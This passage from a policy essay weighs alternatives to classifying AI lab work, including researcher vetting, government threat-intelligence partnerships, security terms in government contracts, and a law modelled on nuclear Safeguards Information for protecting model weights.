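A vetting scheme like this would let a lab keep many researchers whom clearances would exclude. In a lab of 1,000 researchers, the citizenship rule might exclude 315 to 470 people. If individual checks turned away one in ten of those people, the lab would lose 32 to 47. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but the real rate would have to be extremely high for vetting to do as much damage as excluding every noncitizen.

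A published framework could also protect companies from lawsuits. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX for allegedly refusing to hire refugees and people with asylum. The company had wrongly said that export control law barred it from employing them. The government dropped the case in 2025. Until the government says clearly what companies may ask and whom they may exclude, nervous labs might fail to investigate anyone properly, or might quietly stop hiring Chinese researchers.

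If federal officials ask the questions in a voluntary check, lying is a crime, much as it is on a clearance form. But the company decides whether to take part and what to do with the results. A researcher who fails the check can work for a rival that never joined the scheme, whereas a researcher without a clearance couldn't do classified work anywhere. Researchers in the scheme also wouldn't have to keep reporting their foreign contacts for as long as they work in the industry, unless the scheme required it.

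### Warnings and help from the government

The partnerships in the White House memorandum can also cover threat intelligence, joint exercises in which government experts attack a company's systems, and better security at data centers. *AI Security Priorities* explains that companies need this help because government hackers have tools and knowledge that no private testing firm can match, and because only the government can set up secure sites with classified protections or run counterintelligence operations against foreign spies.

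The same study estimates that labs could reach the third of RAND's five security levels within about a year and the fourth within two to three years, using private money, but that the fifth would take at least five years and need government support. This is a rough estimate, and some of the researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs and could profit from the recommendations. If the estimate is about right, though, classifying a model in 2027 wouldn't give the lab top-level security before 2032, because someone would still have to build the secure data center.

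Access to secret threat reports is the easiest benefit of classifying AI to get without classifying it, since only the people who read the reports need clearances. The Department of Homeland Security already sponsors clearances for some people at private companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids, so that officials can warn them about attacks. The advocacy group ARI wants the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure too and expand information sharing. *AI Security Priorities* adds that the NSA's AI Security Center could give labs unclassified descriptions of how foreign spies recruit lab staff.

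But a company can ignore the warning. Tal Feldman, Kevin Xiao and Ibrahim Dagher reject this arrangement in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026), arguing that Washington must treat the labs' security as "a national security responsibility, not a private business decision". That's a good argument for making security compulsory, but it doesn't follow that the labs' work must be classified.

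The companies' existing promises are much weaker than that. Six of them met with officials on December 3 to discuss the voluntary White House accord they had signed in September. They agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditor is supposed to monitor whether the models are safe, so it might never check whether a spy could copy them.

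Voluntary arrangements can have some force, because companies know what happened to Anthropic. Mondaq describes the government's review of new models as a voluntary framework backed by the threat of export controls, and mentions reports that officials asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. A company that gets a similar request about security might not feel free to refuse. But officials would rely on private pressure, with no published rules or inspections, and a company with good political connections might well be able to ignore that pressure.

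### Security as a condition of a contract

The government could refuse to buy AI from any company that didn't protect its weights properly. A contract could require background checks, short access lists, inspections and official approval before the company publishes a model. *AI Security Priorities* gives the example of a proposal in the 2026 defense bill to set standards against insider threats for companies that sell AI to the Defense Department.

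Contracts are a closer substitute for classification than an amended trade secret law because they can bind the company that owns the secret. The company would accept a restriction on publishing in exchange for money. Its employees would be bound only by their own agreements with the company, and wouldn't face prosecution under the Espionage Act for breaking them.

The memorandum of June 5 uses contracts for a different purpose. It orders agencies to make sure no company can switch off or secretly change an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA official, calls termination the "backstop". He connects the rule to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to let the military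 use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

That dispute also shows the limits of this kind of pressure. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it risked losing business, and a company that earns nearly all its money from private customers might also refuse expensive security rules. Ending a contract hurts the government too. Nguyen says the United States depends on technology it can't replicate or easily give up. The memorandum lets agencies grant exceptions for up to a year, and an official who badly needs the best model will be tempted to grant one.

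### Whether classification is the only complete package

The table compares these tools as they could work under current law, except for the amended trade secret law.

| Tool | Is it compulsory? | Can it stop the owner from publishing? | How long does it bind staff? | Does it bring secret threat reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Yes | Probably not, if the owner publishes to everyone | While the technology stays controlled | No |
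| Amended trade secret law | Yes, for people other than the owner | No | While the trade secret lasts | No |
| Partnerships and vetting help | No | No | While they work at a participating company | Yes, for cleared staff |
| Government contract | Only after the company signs | Yes, if the contract says so | As long as their agreements say | Possibly, for cleared staff |
| Classification | Yes | Yes | For life, unless the government releases them | Yes, for cleared staff who need them |

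No other row has everything. Supporters of classification can argue that a mixture of the other tools would leave gaps through which secrets would leak. Suppose a lab joins a partnership, signs a defense contract and vets its staff carefully, but goes bankrupt three years later. The contract ends, someone buys the computers, and the researchers go their separate ways. One of them writes a paper about the training method. There may be nobody left who wants to sue her, and if she is an American publishing openly, export controls probably don't apply. If the method were classified, she would still have to submit the paper for review, and prosecutors could still charge her for publishing it.

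A single system would also be harder for companies to avoid. Leopold Aschenbrenner complains in Situational Awareness that labs compare their security with that of "random tech startups" instead of "key national defense projects". Labs could keep making that comparison if each measure came from a different agency and they could decline many of them.

But the package is harder to get than it looks in the table. Officials might need a contract or a new law before they could validly classify a model that a company built with its own money. Classification would then require cooperation from the company or Congress, as the other tools do.

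Congress also has other ways to stop owners from disclosing information. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can order an inventor to keep an invention secret even if it belongs entirely to him. An inventor who disobeys can face two years in prison. The law applies only to inventions in patent applications, though, so an AI lab can avoid it by not applying for a patent.

The best precedent comes from nuclear power. In 1980 Congress created a category called Safeguards Information, which covers material such as the detailed security plans of nuclear plants. The information isn't classified, and much of it belongs to private companies, but they must keep it locked up and share it only with people who need to know it and have passed a background check. Those people don't need a security clearance. A willful violation can bring two years in prison, or 20 if the person meant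 to hurt the United States or help a foreign country.

A similar law for model weights could impose compulsory rules, background checks and criminal penalties, and bar owners from publishing the weights. A few cleared employees could receive the secret threat reports. The law would probably work less well for algorithmic insights, because a secret idea about training is much harder to define than a nuclear plant's security plan. A ban on publishing ideas would also raise harder First Amendment questions. Such rules are easy to enforce at nuclear plants because the plants can't operate without a federal license. AI companies don't need a license to train a model, so Congress would have to decide which agency could inspect them and what it could do if they refused.
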